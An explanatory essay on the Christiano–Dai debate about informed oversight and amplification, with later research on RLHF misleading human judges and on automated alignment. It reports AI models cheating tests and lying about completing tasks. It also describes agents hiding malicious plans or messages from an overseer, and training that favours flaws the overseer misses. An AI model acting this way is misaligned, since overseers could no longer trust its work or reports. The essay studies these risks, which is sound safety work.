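A reader proposed a safeguard against bad examples. The designer splits the training data into 30 parts, trains a separate model on every combination of ten parts, and rejects any action that even one model flags as bad. Twenty mislabelled examples can spoil at most 20 parts, so at least one model will have learned from clean data. This would take about 30 million models, though the reader meant it only as an illustration. The scheme protects against occasional slips but would not help with disguised copies, because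 B would have accepted almost all of them and the errors would be in every part.

Dai doubted that plagiarism and inner optimisers belonged to the same problem, since a copied picture is neither a catastrophe nor a sign of a hidden goal. Christiano answered that both require B to find out everything A knows about how good an action is. B needs this knowledge to reward the right behaviour and for adversarial training, in which designers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train the model to behave well on them. Adversarial training also requires B to discover the conditions under which A would act differently, which the three examples don't illustrate.

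Another participant described an agent that searches for plans that serve a malicious goal and also look good to B, then submits one with an ordinary explanation. Dai expected training to remove such an agent, since a similar agent that cared more about B's approval would earn higher scores. The participant agreed in theory but said that reinforcement learning does not reliably find the best agent. Dai's argument also requires the malicious plan to score lower than an honest one, but hiding a message in a cat picture doesn't lower the picture's score.

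The participant was unsure whether the malicious agent would succeed against a more powerful B. The main concern was that nobody could explain why the outcome would be good, while the accounts of how it might be bad were speculative. The examples support this concern better than they support the stronger claim that training will produce deceptive agents.

### How much of the agent the overseer has to understand

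Dai separately asked whether informed oversight amounted to reverse engineering. If B understands everything in A and training adjusts A a little at a time, B is in effect writing A by hand. Dai thought this would probably be less effective than letting AI systems write programs freely, and that even free programming would probably do worse than ordinary machine learning. Informed oversight would then be uncompetitive, which was Christiano's objection to refusing unfamiliar actions.

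Christiano replied that B needs to understand only which facts A knows. B can even rely on an intuition just because it has given good results, but B has to do more when the intuition also reflects facts about the world that B cannot check against those results.

His example was Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician who wrote down many results without proofs. Suppose B checks 100 claims from a source like Ramanujan and proves them all. The source's claims may be generally true, or they may be true only where B can check them. Both hypotheses predict the same 100 successes, so by Bayes' rule the successes do not change the odds between them. If B initially considered the first hypothesis nine times as likely as the second, the odds will still be nine to one after a million successful checks.

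Dai worried that the second hypothesis might get a probability of almost 50 per cent, which would be especially unsafe if a scheme relied on such judgements repeatedly. Even if each judgement had a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance of getting all of them right over ten rounds of amplification, with a separate judgement in each, would be only about 35 per cent. Christiano questioned where the 50 per cent came from. He also thought that selective truthfulness would probably be catastrophic only if the source was trying to push the system off course.

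B cannot learn from the source's claims alone whether it is trying to do so. Christiano's reply shows that B's task is smaller than reverse engineering, but it does not show that B can do the task efficiently enough to be competitive. He also acknowledged that the idea of knowing everything another system knows still needed a more precise definition.

### Flaws that training finds without intent

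The original examples assume that A knows about the flaw in its output. But Dai pointed out that the training process may be what searches for high scores, and that it can reinforce a thought that happens to exploit a weakness in B's evaluation even if A doesn't plan to deceive B.

Suppose that 1 per cent of A's outputs have a feature that hides a flaw, and that B scores these outputs 0.9 and all others 0.8. In each round, training multiplies the frequency of each kind of output by its score, then rescales the frequencies to total 100 per cent. The odds of a flawed output grow by a factor of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, per round. After 40 rounds more than half of the outputs are flawed, and after about 80 rounds 99 per cent are. This can happen without A or the designer noticing the feature.

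This also shows a limit of the argument for adequate oversight, which covers only the scores that A expects. Even if B knew everything A knew, it would still make mistakes that A cannot predict. Training uses the scores that B actually gives, so it can favour outputs that B scores too highly by mistake.

A researcher who discussed this with Dai was more optimistic. He proposed inspecting A throughout training. He also expected the training process to be much less clever than the model it produces, and many attacks to depend on knowledge that informed oversight would give B. Dai replied that a simple process with enough computing power could eventually find flaws that a cleverer agent would miss, and that ruling out one class of attack does little good if others remain. The researcher agreed that a strong argument would have to cover every class, and that how to look for attacks was still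 a very open question.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. The researchers applied a standard version of RLHF, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each of the model's answers to reading questions and solutions to programming problems. After training, the model was better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which they accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1 per cent for the reading questions and 18.3 per cent for the programs.

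Nobody asked the model to mislead anyone, and it could have produced this result without knowing which of its outputs were wrong. But the judges were people with little time, rather than the more capable overseer described in 2016. The experiment shows that training can lead a model to exploit a judge's weaknesses without anyone intending it, but it doesn't show how often this would happen with a stronger judge.

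### Christiano's revised view and a 2026 argument

Christiano later noted that by the end of 2016 he no longer considered informed oversight the most serious problem. But in the exchange with Dai he still maintained that amplification needs informed oversight to be a good training scheme. The 2021 work on eliciting latent knowledge addresses a version of the same problem.

A related concern has come up again in discussions of using AI to do alignment research. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to assess whether the next is safe. They set aside deliberate sabotage by the agents and focus on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an honesty test shows about how a model will behave in use. Training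 on human approval teaches agents to produce research that looks right to reviewers, so any remaining errors will tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

Suppose that research contains 90 easy errors, of which reviewers catch 90 per cent, and ten hard ones, of which they catch 10 per cent. Reviewers miss nine of each kind, or 18 per cent of all errors. Now suppose that training reduces each kind by the percentage that reviewers catch. Nine errors of each kind remain, and reviewers miss about half of them, up from 18 per cent before training.

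But the number of missed errors has fallen from 18 to nine, so concentration alone makes the remaining errors harder to find without making the research less reliable. It becomes dangerous if reviewers relax because they see so few errors, or if training creates new errors that are hard to detect. The results of Wen and colleagues suggest that training can create such errors, since people accepted more wrong answers while the model's performance did not improve.

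Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to find. Some of these errors may not resemble human mistakes. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model under test that it is being evaluated. Agents that share weights and training data may also make the same mistakes, which is a particular concern for amplification.

Bowkis and colleagues' evidence that current models make serious errors is stronger than their evidence about which errors reviewers miss. They cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45 per cent of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 lied about having completed a task in 29 per cent of samples. Neither figure measures whether errors are concentrated where reviewers miss them, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still relatively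 easy to catch.

Automated research may be safer where success is easier to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and warns that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. It also calls its measures only proxies for how a model will behave in use, so even for these failures, training might improve the score without fixing the problem.

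Bowkis and colleagues consider human reviewers whose judgement is flawed and agents that may eventually surpass them, while the 2016 examples give the overseer the advantage. Their argument also covers errors that no agent knows about, which informed oversight would not reveal. They suggest testing review methods by having an agent hide errors in a body of research while a second team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. This would show which planted errors escape review, although errors planted on request may differ from those that training favours without anyone noticing.
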